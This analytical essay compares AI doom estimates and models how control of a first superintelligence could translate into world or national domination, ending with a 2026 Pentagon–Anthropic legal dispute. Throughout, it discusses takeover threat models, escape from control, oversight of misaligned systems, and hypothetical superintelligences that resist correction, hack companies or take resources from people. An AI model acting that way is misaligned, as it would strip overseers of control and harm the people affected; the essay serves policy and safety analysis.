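Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who comments on AI, gives the lowest estimate in the range. He told the interviewer Liron Shapira, in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, that his estimate is "literally zero", even though he expects AI to start improving itself within a year. He argues that AI is a game with many players, in which somebody has to pay for every data centre, and that this prevents any single system from taking control of the future. The need for money and hardware is a real constraint, but it would not stop many systems from together crowding people out, and an estimate of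 exactly zero makes no allowance for error.

| Who | Estimate | Of what | Condition or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leadership | Over 90% | Extinction | No aggressive policy response soon |
| Christiano | About 50% | AI takeover | Developers build AI as fast and easily as they can |
| Hinton | 10–20% | End of humanity | Within thirty years |
| Surveyed researchers (median) | 5% | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Within 100 years |
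| Narayanan | 0% | Extinction | By 2050 |

These numbers measure different probabilities, so averaging them would make little sense. An estimate with a deadline also includes the chance that nobody builds superintelligence in time. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that superintelligence causes extinction within thirty years and a 40% chance that it is built by then. That implies a 25% chance of extinction within that period if superintelligence is built. This conditional chance is what matters when deciding which outcomes to discuss.

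### How to divide attention

A reasonable rule is to give an outcome attention in proportion to its probability multiplied by its stakes and by how much people can change it. If any of these is very small, the outcome deserves little attention. Doomers neglect questions about who controls superintelligence because they think anyone is very unlikely to control it.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the rule works. Let extinction be worth 0, tyranny by whoever controls the system 0.2, a world that never builds superintelligence 0.6, and good shared control 1. Somebody will build superintelligence unless others stop them. Let *q* be the chance that the system escapes control once built and kills everyone. If people control it, good shared control and tyranny are equally likely, so controlled superintelligence is worth 0.6 on average. Building it is therefore worth 0.6(1 − *q*).

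Now compare two efforts:

- Better control raises the chance that a controlled system leads to good shared control from 50% to 60%. This gains 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) × (1 − *q*), or 0.08(1 − *q*).
- Prevention lowers the chance that anyone builds the system by ten percentage points. This gains 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.6(1 − *q*)), or 0.06*q*.

For someone close to MIRI's view, with *q* at 0.95, better control gains 0.004 and prevention gains 0.057, about fourteen times as much. With *q* at 0.2, better control gains 0.064 and prevention only 0.012. The two gains are equal when *q* is about 0.57, so putting prevention first does not require near-certainty of disaster. But someone who sees a one in five chance of extinction should still care more about who controls the system than about prevention.

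The result depends heavily on the value assigned to a world without superintelligence. People who think it would mean permanently giving up cures and wealth might value it at 0.3, while those who see a halt as a delay that keeps better outcomes open might value it at 0.9.

| Value of "never built" | Gain from prevention at *q* = 0.2 | Gain from prevention at *q* = 0.95 | *q* at which both efforts gain the same |
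|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.018 | 0.027 | 0.79 |
| 0.6 | 0.012 | 0.057 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.042 | 0.087 | 0.36 |

The negative figure means that prevention would do harm, which happens at a value of 0.3 whenever *q* is below 0.5. So two people can agree completely about the danger and still disagree about a ban.

An actor's leverage can matter just as much. Suppose a company's lawyer, who can influence who controls the company's systems but can do little to stop the industry, could move the chance of good control by ten points and the chance of building by only one. Her two efforts would be equally valuable at a *q* of 0.93. For a diplomat with the opposite leverage, they would be equally valuable at 0.12. Few people could move either chance by a whole point, but the comparison depends only on the ratio between the two effects.

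Alignment research or better security could also lower *q* itself. Lowering it by ten points gains 0.06 whatever its starting value. At Christiano's even odds, that is more than the gain from either better control (0.04) or prevention (0.03). This fits his advice to slow down until security and safety methods have caught up. Doomers can accept the arithmetic, but they doubt that present methods could lower *q* that much soon.

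The efforts can also interfere with each other. Racing to ensure a democracy gets superintelligence first might improve the chance of good control by ten points, but the haste might also raise *q*. If *q* starts at 0.2, the whole benefit disappears once *q* rises above about 0.29.

### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne instead ask how humanity could survive. They describe a case for doom with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. In each survival story, one of these premises is false.

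In the story the three philosophers call technical plateau, a scientific barrier prevents superintelligent AI. One argument for this is that intelligence consists of many separate abilities, so there may be no single scale on which a machine could far surpass people. The philosophers answer that systems of roughly human ability could already threaten humanity, and that the talent and money going into AI make such systems likely soon. In this story, people would need to do very little, because the barrier would protect them whatever they did.

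In the cultural plateau scenario, humanity bans AI research that could lead to systems powerful enough to destroy it. The whole world would have to agree, but every country has an interest in the benefits of advanced AI. The paper recommends using accidents, when they happen, to win support for a ban. The Hugging Face incident is an early indication of how that might go. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act was proposed two months later, but neither the United States nor China had adopted a ban by November. A small accident may not win enough support for a ban, and a much larger one could come too late.

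In the alignment story, powerful AI systems have goals that lead them to leave humanity alive. The obstacles are that AI systems and people would want the same scarce resources, and that people plan to control AI, which gives it a reason to resist. The recommended response is to cooperate with AI systems by creating conditions in which they would do well by coexisting with people. The researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, hopes for something similar. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026) reports that his P(doom) is down to 5%, although he no longer considers global coordination plausible. He hopes that aligned AI systems will recognise shared notions of what is good and form defensive coalitions.

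In the oversight story, some AI systems have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them. The more powerful the systems become, the more reliable these safeguards must be, and people can only make them so reliable. Pursuing this outcome means preventing accidents and monitoring any system that might be misaligned, which could make the alignment story harder to bring about. If human attempts at control are a cause of conflict, closer monitoring and a readiness to disable systems may add to it.

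Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare the four survival stories to layers of Swiss cheese. Doom occurs only if all four layers fail. If the layers were independent and each had a 50% chance of holding, the risk would be about 6%. To lower it to the superforecasters' 0.38%, each layer would need about a 75% chance of holding. They conclude that optimists would have to be unreasonably confident in their survival stories to rule out a significant risk.

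By the same arithmetic, MIRI's figure requires extreme assumptions. It assumes weak policy, which rules out the ban and leaves three layers. For the risk to reach 90%, each layer could have only about a 3.5% chance of working. However, the layers are probably not independent. Developers who do not understand their systems well enough to give them the right goals may also fail to notice the wrong ones. When failures tend to occur together like this, the risk is higher than simple multiplication suggests, so MIRI's figure needs less extreme assumptions.

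The paper's definitions also make high estimates of doom easier to reach. The paper covers the next few thousand years and counts people as not having survived if they can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives.

These stories help explain why doomers concentrate on so few outcomes. Doomers think alignment and oversight will almost certainly fail, and nobody can control whether a scientific barrier exists. That leaves the ban, which is also unlikely to succeed, but people can at least work towards it.

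### Reasons to keep discussing the other outcomes

The example above gave loss of control a value of zero, but many people would not, since it could also mean a comfortable life under AI rule. If the average outcome of losing control were worth 0.3, prevention would gain half as much as before and would overtake better control only once *q* reached 0.73. P(doom) also depends on how doom is defined. Shapira gives the example of Narayanan, who puts P(doom) at zero but sees a 5% chance that by 2050 humans will have discarded every human body in favour of silicon, which many people would call doom.

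A ban on building superintelligence can also appeal to people with a low P(doom), even those who reject the doomer argument entirely. Stephen Casper, who is about to become a professor of public policy at Harvard, worries relatively little about extinction and more that a few companies will wield extremely powerful AI and weaken the public. He told Shapira in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* that he supports a pause and wants to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. That research would be harmful if the creators were the main danger. In the example, someone who expects control to end in tyranny nine times out of ten gains about 0.038 from prevention at a *q* of 0.2, three times the original figure.

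*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the future depends on more than whether humanity aligns AI or loses power to it for good. Even if alignment succeeds, humanity can't leave all its other problems for AI to solve. Some, such as new biological weapons and swarms of armed drones, will arrive before aligned superintelligence does. Others, such as the concentration of power, may need solutions in advance, so the paper proposes spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries now. It also suggests starting early on rules for property in space and for the rights of digital beings.

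How much this should persuade a doomer depends on the problem. Biological weapons would threaten people even under a halt, because AI well short of superintelligence could help to make them, so preparing for them is worthwhile at any *q*. Rules for property in space matter mostly if humans stay in charge, which has a one-in-twenty chance at a *q* of 0.95. Work on those rules could still be worthwhile if it takes few resources, hardly anyone else is doing it and nobody can do it later. But if it takes people or political attention away from prevention, a doomer has good reason to leave it aside.

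People who expect AI to be a normal technology reject the premise altogether. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, thinks highly of AI's abilities and has argued at times that something like human-level general intelligence may already exist. Yet he told Yascha Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, that extinction by AI is like an alien landing, in that he can't rule it out but sees no reason to worry about it. He thinks the risk is made up and that people take it seriously mainly because of science fiction. Films may well have shaped how people imagine the danger, but that has no bearing on whether MIRI's or Christiano's arguments are sound. His comparison with aliens is also weak, because several large companies are actively trying to build superintelligent AI.

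### Three camps and the outcomes they see

Dominance is one of the three doctrines that Amadori and colleagues describe. Its believers assume that whoever operates a superintelligence will be able to control it, so their *q* in the example is low. They mostly discuss who wins. Some hope that a coalition of democracies will take the lead and then offer its rivals a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits on AI. They still see China as a serious contender, so they say their side must try to stay ahead, without claiming that it will succeed.

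Believers in extinction have a high *q*, so American and Chinese victories look the same to them. When they hear that China is catching up, they see another party that has to join a halt, while believers in dominance see a reason to go faster.

Believers in replacement find all four outcomes in the example unlikely, except perhaps that nobody builds superintelligence, and they can learn very little from calculations about *q*. They discuss what follows when AI takes over human work, including unemployment, concentrated wealth, mass manipulation, and decisions for which no person takes responsibility. The most extreme of them think humans will take part in the economy only as owners of capital and consumers.

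Amadori and colleagues note that many experts hedge between the doctrines. Someone who gives equal weight to a *q* of 0.2 and a *q* of 0.95 has an average *q* of 0.575, almost exactly the point at which better control and prevention are equally valuable. They have good reason to discuss both who would control superintelligence and how to stop it.

Even a convinced doomer cannot ignore the dominance doctrine. A government that believes it could control a superintelligence and use it to gain power over all its rivals has a strong motive to build one. Even if that belief is false, it makes a halt harder to achieve. Doomers therefore need to know whether leaders believe that anyone can win, though they can skip the question of how a winner should use its power.

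## Would control of the first superintelligence mean control of the world?

Believers in dominance assume that the first superintelligence would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines this in *Superintelligence* (2014) as technological and other advantages great enough for "complete world domination", a definition quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). It requires only the ability to dominate, so a government could have a decisive strategic advantage and never use it.

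### What has to go right for the holder

The first superintelligence would give its holder control of the world only if all of the following were true:

1. The system obeys its holder, even when the orders are illegal or violent.
2. The lead over rivals lasts long enough to use.
3. The system's intelligence turns into physical or military power, such as factories, robots and weapons.
4. Other countries' nuclear weapons no longer deter the holder, because they fail or because the holder finds a way around them.
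5. Nobody intervenes first.

If each of these five had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all were true would be about 33%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%. But they are not independent. A more capable system would be better both at designing weapons and at finding weaknesses in nuclear forces, so the chance that all five are true could be higher than the product of their separate chances. Rushing to protect a lead lowers the chance, because it makes the system less likely to obey.

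Some historical evidence supports the idea that knowledge can be turned into power. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a forum post on historical parallels to the risks of superintelligence, gives the example of Portugal, a small country that coerced much larger societies with only modestly better ships, cannon and navigation. But Portugal already had its ships, whereas a superintelligence would start as software in a data centre, and its holder would need people, machines and raw materials to turn a design into a weapon. The Portuguese also mostly took control of ports and sea routes, not the large states behind them.

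Nuclear weapons are probably the hardest obstacle. To disarm a nuclear power, the holder of the superintelligence would have to find that country's submarines and mobile launchers, shoot down its missiles or disable its chain of command. The attack would have to succeed almost completely, because the missiles from one surviving submarine could destroy many cities. A superintelligence might find a way, but its holder could not rehearse the whole attack beforehand. The attempt would also take time, during which a rival might sabotage the project or the holder's own government might take it over.

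### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone, if its economy outgrew all the others. Suppose two economies start out equal, and AI lets one grow by 150% a year and the other by 100%. After ten years, the first would be about nine times as large as the second. With growth rates of 3% and 2%, which are closer to the usual rates in rich countries, it would be only 10% larger.

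The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Introducing Plan A* uses these fast growth rates for the United States and China and concludes that America could easily crush China. Economic size alone doesn't support that conclusion. The American economy is already hundreds of times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States has not been able to disarm North Korea. The post discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, also described in Axios' *First look* (2026), to delay superintelligence until 2040. The proposal would address the danger of unequal growth by confining AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all the countries involved monitor.

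Tom Davidson, who wrote the essay for the research group Forethought, argues that growth could also speed up as an economy gets larger. With artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do physical as well as mental work, a country could invest its output in more chips and robots, which would produce more output to invest. In his simplest model, a country that starts with output *Y*₀ has output *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*) after time *t*, where *k* is a constant. Its growth rate is *k* times its current output, so a larger economy grows faster.

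Under the growth formula, if one country starts with twice the output of another and they do not trade or copy each other's technology, the smaller economy will not quite have doubled by the time the larger has grown a hundredfold. The larger will then produce 99% of their combined output. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so physical limits would have to end this growth at some point. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

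Trade changes the result, because countries that trade grow more like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if all countries got AGI at the same time, the rest of the world could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world without trading with it, a single country would need more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that level. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. A 25% share can't grow eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, from 1:3 to 8:3, the share would be 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

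A country that stopped trading would lose goods it cannot make. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover how the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson replies that if a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. The loss would also be brief if economies doubled every year or faster. The leading country could threaten to stop trading to get better terms, or it could withdraw from trade gradually.

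He finds fairly convincing the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model helped others build similar systems, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. The leader's companies would also want to sell abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company could earn a great deal by telling German workers how to build better robots in German factories. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would then be in Germany.

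To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that would make Americans richer. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks this effort would most likely come from a group of allies extending their current chip export controls, or possibly from a small group that had seized power in a coup. The allies might hesitate, because once they had left everyone else behind, some of them could do the same to the others. He doubts that this risk would stop a group with a common ideology, or a single country whose government could prevent a split.

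Expanding into space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that took control of most of the rest would have far more energy than anyone could produce on Earth. But if each country could claim resources only in proportion to its share of the world economy, expansion would preserve the leader's advantage without increasing it.

### Whether rivals would have similar AI in time

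In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter who calls the *AI 2027* scenario their best guess disputes Davidson's argument about copying, objecting that people copy at a human pace. If one country advanced a hundred times as fast as normal, engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to take a new product apart and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Human spies would also learn less, because nobody could plant a person among AI systems that do all the research.

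Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying as well as invention. He was assuming that both sides had capable AI, while the commenter was assuming that only one did. Both accept that a country with equally good AI could copy almost as fast as the leader invented, but they disagree about how long other countries would have to wait for AI that good. Davidson estimates that in a very fast intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times more researchers, who also think four times faster and are much smarter. He concedes that Germany, relying on Chinese AI that was six months behind, might well fail to catch up.

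The commenter also thinks that a six-month lead at a hundred times the normal pace would equal about fifty years of military progress. On this view, even Israel could outgrow the world if it were six months ahead and nobody attacked or blockaded it. But the commenter takes back the version in which Israel has 5% of the world's compute and the United States has more than ten times as much, because the Americans would soon catch up.

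How fast factories and robots can multiply matters as much as the length of the lead. The table shows how quickly the leader's productive capital (factories, machines and so on) would have to double to exceed everyone else's before the lead ran out, if everyone else's capital stayed the same.

| Leader's starting share of the world's productive capital | Doublings needed | Doubling time with a six-month lead | Doubling time with a two-year lead |
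|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6 | 3.8 months | 15 months |
| 5% | 4.2 | 1.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 1% | 6.6 | 27 days | 3.6 months |

Davidson has estimated that capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, a country starting with 25% would succeed with a two-year lead but not a six-month one, and a country starting with 5% would fail with either. He has since added that faster doubling is more plausible if it begins only after a software intelligence explosion. The commenter gives a chance of more than 5% but less than half that superintelligent systems could design and build something like self-replicating nanomachines in under three months.

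The essay applies the same reasoning to a single company. If a company acquired $1 trillion of productive capital and doubled it every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If doubling took a year instead, it would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. Davidson thinks a company could conceivably succeed but probably would not, because it would first need a monopoly on the best AI and its government would have strong reasons to intervene.

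Existing companies would have bargaining power too. ASML could refuse to work with the leader, wait six months and make a deal with a rival. The commenter expects a superintelligence to get around this by hacking ASML, buying it or paying its suppliers to switch sides. That assumes the superintelligence would be very good at hacking and persuasion, and that the authorities would do little to stop it. A country with a large economy and a lead of a year or more could plausibly outgrow the rest. For a small country or a company to do the same, its factories would have to multiply far faster than anyone has achieved.

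### Why an obedient superintelligence could end democracy

Someone could use a superintelligence to take over their own country without controlling the world. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, a forum essay, argues that this would probably happen even with an aligned system built by a democracy. Liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no single person can do too much damage. Officials, police and soldiers are part of that balance, but a ruler would no longer need their cooperation if an AI could do their work and defeat any who resisted.

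The essay describes a scenario in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the project decides to seize power. The superintelligence defeats the army if the president sends troops to capture the data centres, and the agency refuses if Congress orders it to hand over the system. Elections and rights might survive, but only as long as the person in control allowed them.

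The essay suggests two ways to keep control of the first superintelligence from becoming control of the world. The first is for AI to advance slowly under the control of many people, so that each new generation might be too weak to overpower all the copies of the previous one. But the best models need huge data centres, and spreading them widely would also help people who wanted to misuse them. The second is to build a superintelligence that protects democracy and refuses any order to violate people's rights. It would have to resist even its makers' attempts to change this, so they could not correct a mistake in how they had defined democracy. It might also block a better form of government devised later.

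Some readers pointed out that democracy survived the atomic bomb, and that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed it, did not take over the country. But he would have needed pilots, officials and an army to rule with the bomb, and all of them could have refused, whereas an obedient superintelligence could replace them. Others expected the government to step in before the project was finished, or several superintelligences to keep one another in check. These objections are stronger because they concern the period before any one person has an overwhelming advantage.

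A coup is easier than world domination in one respect, because ordinary citizens have no nuclear weapons to deter the person in control. But the essay borrows the claim that a superintelligence could defeat any army from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and it says little about how the system would get weapons or robots. Until it had them, the police could arrest the head of the project and cut off the electricity. The argument is convincing if a superintelligence can acquire physical power quickly, but if that takes years, a government that knows about the danger has time to act.

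### Would one human ruler be terrible or tolerable?

Two forum writers have debated what would happen if one person gained control of the world. One, cousin_it, thinks that rule by one or a few people with obedient AI would probably have terrible results. The other, in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, puts the probability of a good or very good outcome at 90–99% and that of a very bad one at 1–10%.

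Optimists argue that rulers have mostly done harm because they were insecure, badly informed or short of something they wanted. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the people of the Congo to get rubber, and Russian nobles exploited their serfs most harshly when facing ruin themselves. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that output collapsed. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, could ask for the truth at any time, and could make everyone rich at almost no cost. Optimists expect secure power to make most people kinder over decades or centuries.

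Nobody has ever held power of this kind. The optimist uses this to discount the record of past tyrants, but it also means there is no direct evidence that secure power improves people. The essay's Russian example is based on little specialist knowledge, since its account of serfdom comes entirely from asking two AI models. Nobody could remove a ruler who turned out badly, and the essay concedes that competition for power favours bad people and makes them worse, and that a ruler could refuse to hear criticism forever.

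Even on the optimist's figures, there may be a one-in-ten chance of a permanent disaster. One of the essay's reasons for accepting this risk is that the alternative is worse. If many people had AI that could improve itself and invent weapons, one of them might use it to cause enormous destruction, and perhaps only constant surveillance could prevent that. The essay also argues that a small cooperative group would probably be safer than one person and should ideally answer to a democratic process. The comparison with widespread AI is reasonable, but it gives little reason to prefer a single ruler to several governments that keep one another in check.

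The dispute also affects how people should divide their effort. In the earlier example, tyranny had a value of 0.2. Someone who accepted the optimist's argument might raise it to 0.8, which would cut the gain from better control by three quarters. Preventing superintelligence would then do harm if the chance of losing control were 20%.

### "Control Inversion"

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, thinks that no human would win. In *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), he wrote that companies and countries race because each believes that intelligence is power and that it would use this power best. He replies in *Control Inversion* (2025) that as AI becomes more capable and independent, it takes power from its makers instead of giving it to them. The institute's *FLI Newsletter November 2025* (2025) presents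 the paper as a correction to the belief that the first country or company to build superintelligence would gain unprecedented power and wealth.

Aguirre defines meaningful control as the ability to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three reasons why people could not do all of this with a superintelligence. First, they would be trying to control an opponent that thinks faster and plans better than they do. Second, even a perfectly aligned system would be too fast and complex for its owners to meaningfully direct. Third, competition pushes companies to hand more decisions to AI before they have good safeguards.

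The paper illustrates the difference in speed with a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth the speed of their company. For the company, the executive's eight hours of sleep last more than two weeks, and an hour-long meeting lasts about two days. In *Import AI 435*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, explains that even well-meaning staff would start to work around someone who was almost never available, and would gradually take over decisions. He finds this argument quite persuasive and thinks such arguments are getting harder to rebut.

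The analogy shows that a slow human could not supervise every decision, but it is less convincing as an argument that the human would fail to get what they wanted. An airline passenger cannot fly the plane or check the pilot's choices, but usually arrives at the right airport. Likewise, a dictator with a faithfully aligned superintelligence might fail most of Aguirre's tests and still see every rival defeated. His argument therefore shows that the owner of an aligned system would depend on it completely. It would rule out world domination by the owner only if the system's goals differed from the owner's, or drifted away from them later.

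Aguirre accepts that a controllable superintelligence might be possible in theory if developers built it with extreme care, proved mathematically that it behaves as intended and increased its abilities gradually. He says this would require almost completely reversing current priorities. A country that tried it would probably have to give up much of its lead, so the safest way to build a controllable superintelligence could make it harder to build one first.

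### A superintelligence that takes less than everything

If a superintelligence kept power for itself, it might still have reasons not to take everything. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, uses simple economic models to show how its incentives could restrain it. Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, assumes a system that cares nothing for people and wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which people own, and it can buy the zinc or steal it. He then weakens humanity's position step by step:

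- If governments can punish theft, and punishing it costs them less than putting up with it, the system buys the zinc.
- If the system is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move some of their production to a rival. A patient system takes only part of the zinc, so that they stay.
- If people have nowhere to go, a patient system taxes them and leaves them enough zinc to make it worth producing more.
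- If the system has only one chance to take anything, people can produce just enough for themselves until it pays them in advance. It pays if it is patient enough to wait for delivery.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the system, they cannot leave, and it cares little about the future. He expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. One that feared a rival or a shutdown might be less patient.

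The conclusion in the taxation case depends on how patient the system is and whether it needs human labour. Suppose that stealing everything yields 100 units of zinc now and 10 a year afterwards, because people have lost the means and the will to work, while taxing yields 40 every year. The system prefers to tax if it values next year's zinc at two-thirds or more of this year's, since (100 − 40)/(100 − 10) = 2/3. But if it could run the mines with robots after the theft and get 50 units a year, it would steal however patient it was, because theft would yield more both now and later.

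Thompson's models therefore assume that people produce something the system wants and cannot get more cheaply without them. He defends this assumption by saying that a superintelligence would have better uses for its computing power than making zinc. That is a good reason to leave some work to others, but the others could be simple robots. Even if people could still produce something useful, it might be worth less than the land and energy they need to live.

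The models also treat humanity as a single decision-maker. In the last case, billions of people would have to refuse to produce a surplus, although each could gain by producing one anyway. Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient system that wants nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to do less harm, but it is hard to see what they could offer such a system.

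A superintelligence could also be wary of creating something stronger than itself. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a paper by Gans that Thompson cites, argues that a paperclip-making AI would not switch on a second AI designed to accumulate power, because the second AI would take all the resources for itself. The makers of the first AI face the same problem with it. The first AI loses this reason for restraint if it can reliably control what it builds or gather power without help. Thompson assumes that his superintelligence can control any AI that works for it.

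The outcome Thompson counts as avoiding catastrophe would still be very bad for most people. He accepts that a superintelligence might enslave humanity, but argues that it would provide food, healthcare and education if these made its slaves more productive. A human dictator who needed people's work would have the same incentive. The optimist in the debate about a single ruler expects kindness for the opposite reason, that a ruler who needed nothing from people would have no reason to exploit them. If AI can do all useful work, the incentive Thompson describes disappears, and people's treatment depends entirely on what the ruler or the superintelligence wants.

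## Who could seize control of the first superintelligence?

Whatever the first superintelligence would let its holder do, somebody would have to get hold of it. There are four routes:

1. Build it before anyone else does.
2. Own or govern the company that builds it.
3. Compel that company by law or force.
4. Command the system from inside, as a leader of the project or of a government body that uses it.

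Building and owning take money, and compelling takes public authority. Commanding from inside takes a post that other people have entrusted to someone.

### What it costs to build the first one

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on AI data centres and chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). That is roughly Belgium's annual economic output. A fortune of $10 billion would cover 1.4% of the four companies' planned spending, or about five days of it. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans, so the true share is a little smaller.

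A single developer needs less than those four together, but still far more than almost any rich person has. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030. The $10 billion fortune would pay for 1.7% of that. Electricity is a separate obstacle. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026) ranks Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, first, at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nobody can get that much power at short notice, because it requires turbines, grid connections and permits.

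Musk is the best example of someone who used his wealth to enter AI development. He founded his AI company in 2023 and had some of the world's largest data centres within a few years. But although he is the richest person in the world, his models still do not lead. *AI wars*, a July 2026 opinion column in the Hindustan Times, describes him as selling compute to the leading developers at a steep markup.

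In the United States, companies currently have the strongest motive and ability to build very powerful AI (Patell and Guest, 2026, *Demonstrating Restraint*). The US government could afford to compete with them, but it would need their researchers, so a national project would probably begin with persuading or compelling the companies to cooperate. China has money and good researchers but too few of the most advanced chips. A mid-sized state would have to spend a large part of its national income and would still start years behind.

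A billionaire or a small state could avoid this spending by using open models, whose weights anyone can download, but would still be behind the leader. If open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, as estimated, they offer nearly the best AI in the world for the price of the computers to run it. At METR's latest rate, though, a model four months behind handles tasks about half as long, and the gap could mean much more during an intelligence explosion. Rivals can also download the same open model on the same day, so it gives nobody a lead over them. And a company that reached superintelligence might stop selling access to its best systems, which would make them harder to imitate.

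The objection does weaken the claim that the first builder would win everything. If other builders follow closely, each is likely to end up as one power among many.

### Owning the company

In September 2026, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. At that price, $10 billion would buy about 0.7% of the company. Buying half would cost about $700 billion, if the current owners were willing to sell.

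Even a large stake may bring little control, because voting power is not always proportional to shares owned. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta with a minority of its shares, so an outsider could buy a larger stake than his and still be outvoted. At Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half the votes. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors, and a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic can choose most of that company's board. Most of the people who could govern the first superintelligence through ownership are therefore already in position. A smaller investor, or a state that buys shares, can hope for information and some influence.

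Formal control of a company can also fail. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and the board reinstated him within five days. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but they could not run the company without its staff. If AI could do the staff's work, a board or a majority owner would no longer have to give in to such a threat, provided that the AI took orders from them and not from the chief executive.

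### The Pentagon against Anthropic

Two disputes in 2026 tested how far the US government can force an AI company to do what it wants. One began over a contract for Anthropic's model, Claude, which US defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. These restrictions existed only in the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used its model.

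On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act of 1950 to force it to comply. Amodei refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and about an hour later Hegseth barred companies that do business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Several agencies cut off access that day.

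Anthropic could have survived losing the Pentagon as a customer, since their agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic was far more dangerous. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* names Amazon, Google and Nvidia among the companies that would have had to cut ties. A developer that loses its suppliers of chips and cloud computing cannot train its next model.

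Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and struck most of them down on 27 August. The law Hegseth had cited lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an adversary might sabotage them. Lin found that it did not allow him to order a boycott by all defence contractors. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had given the company no hearing beforehand. The day after the Pentagon finalised the designation, the official who had written the risk assessment emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

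But Hegseth had also used a second law, from 2018, and the government won the case over that one. The federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under that law in April, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026), and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority held that the 2018 law does not require malicious intent, while the dissenting judge thought that it does, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well, but said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

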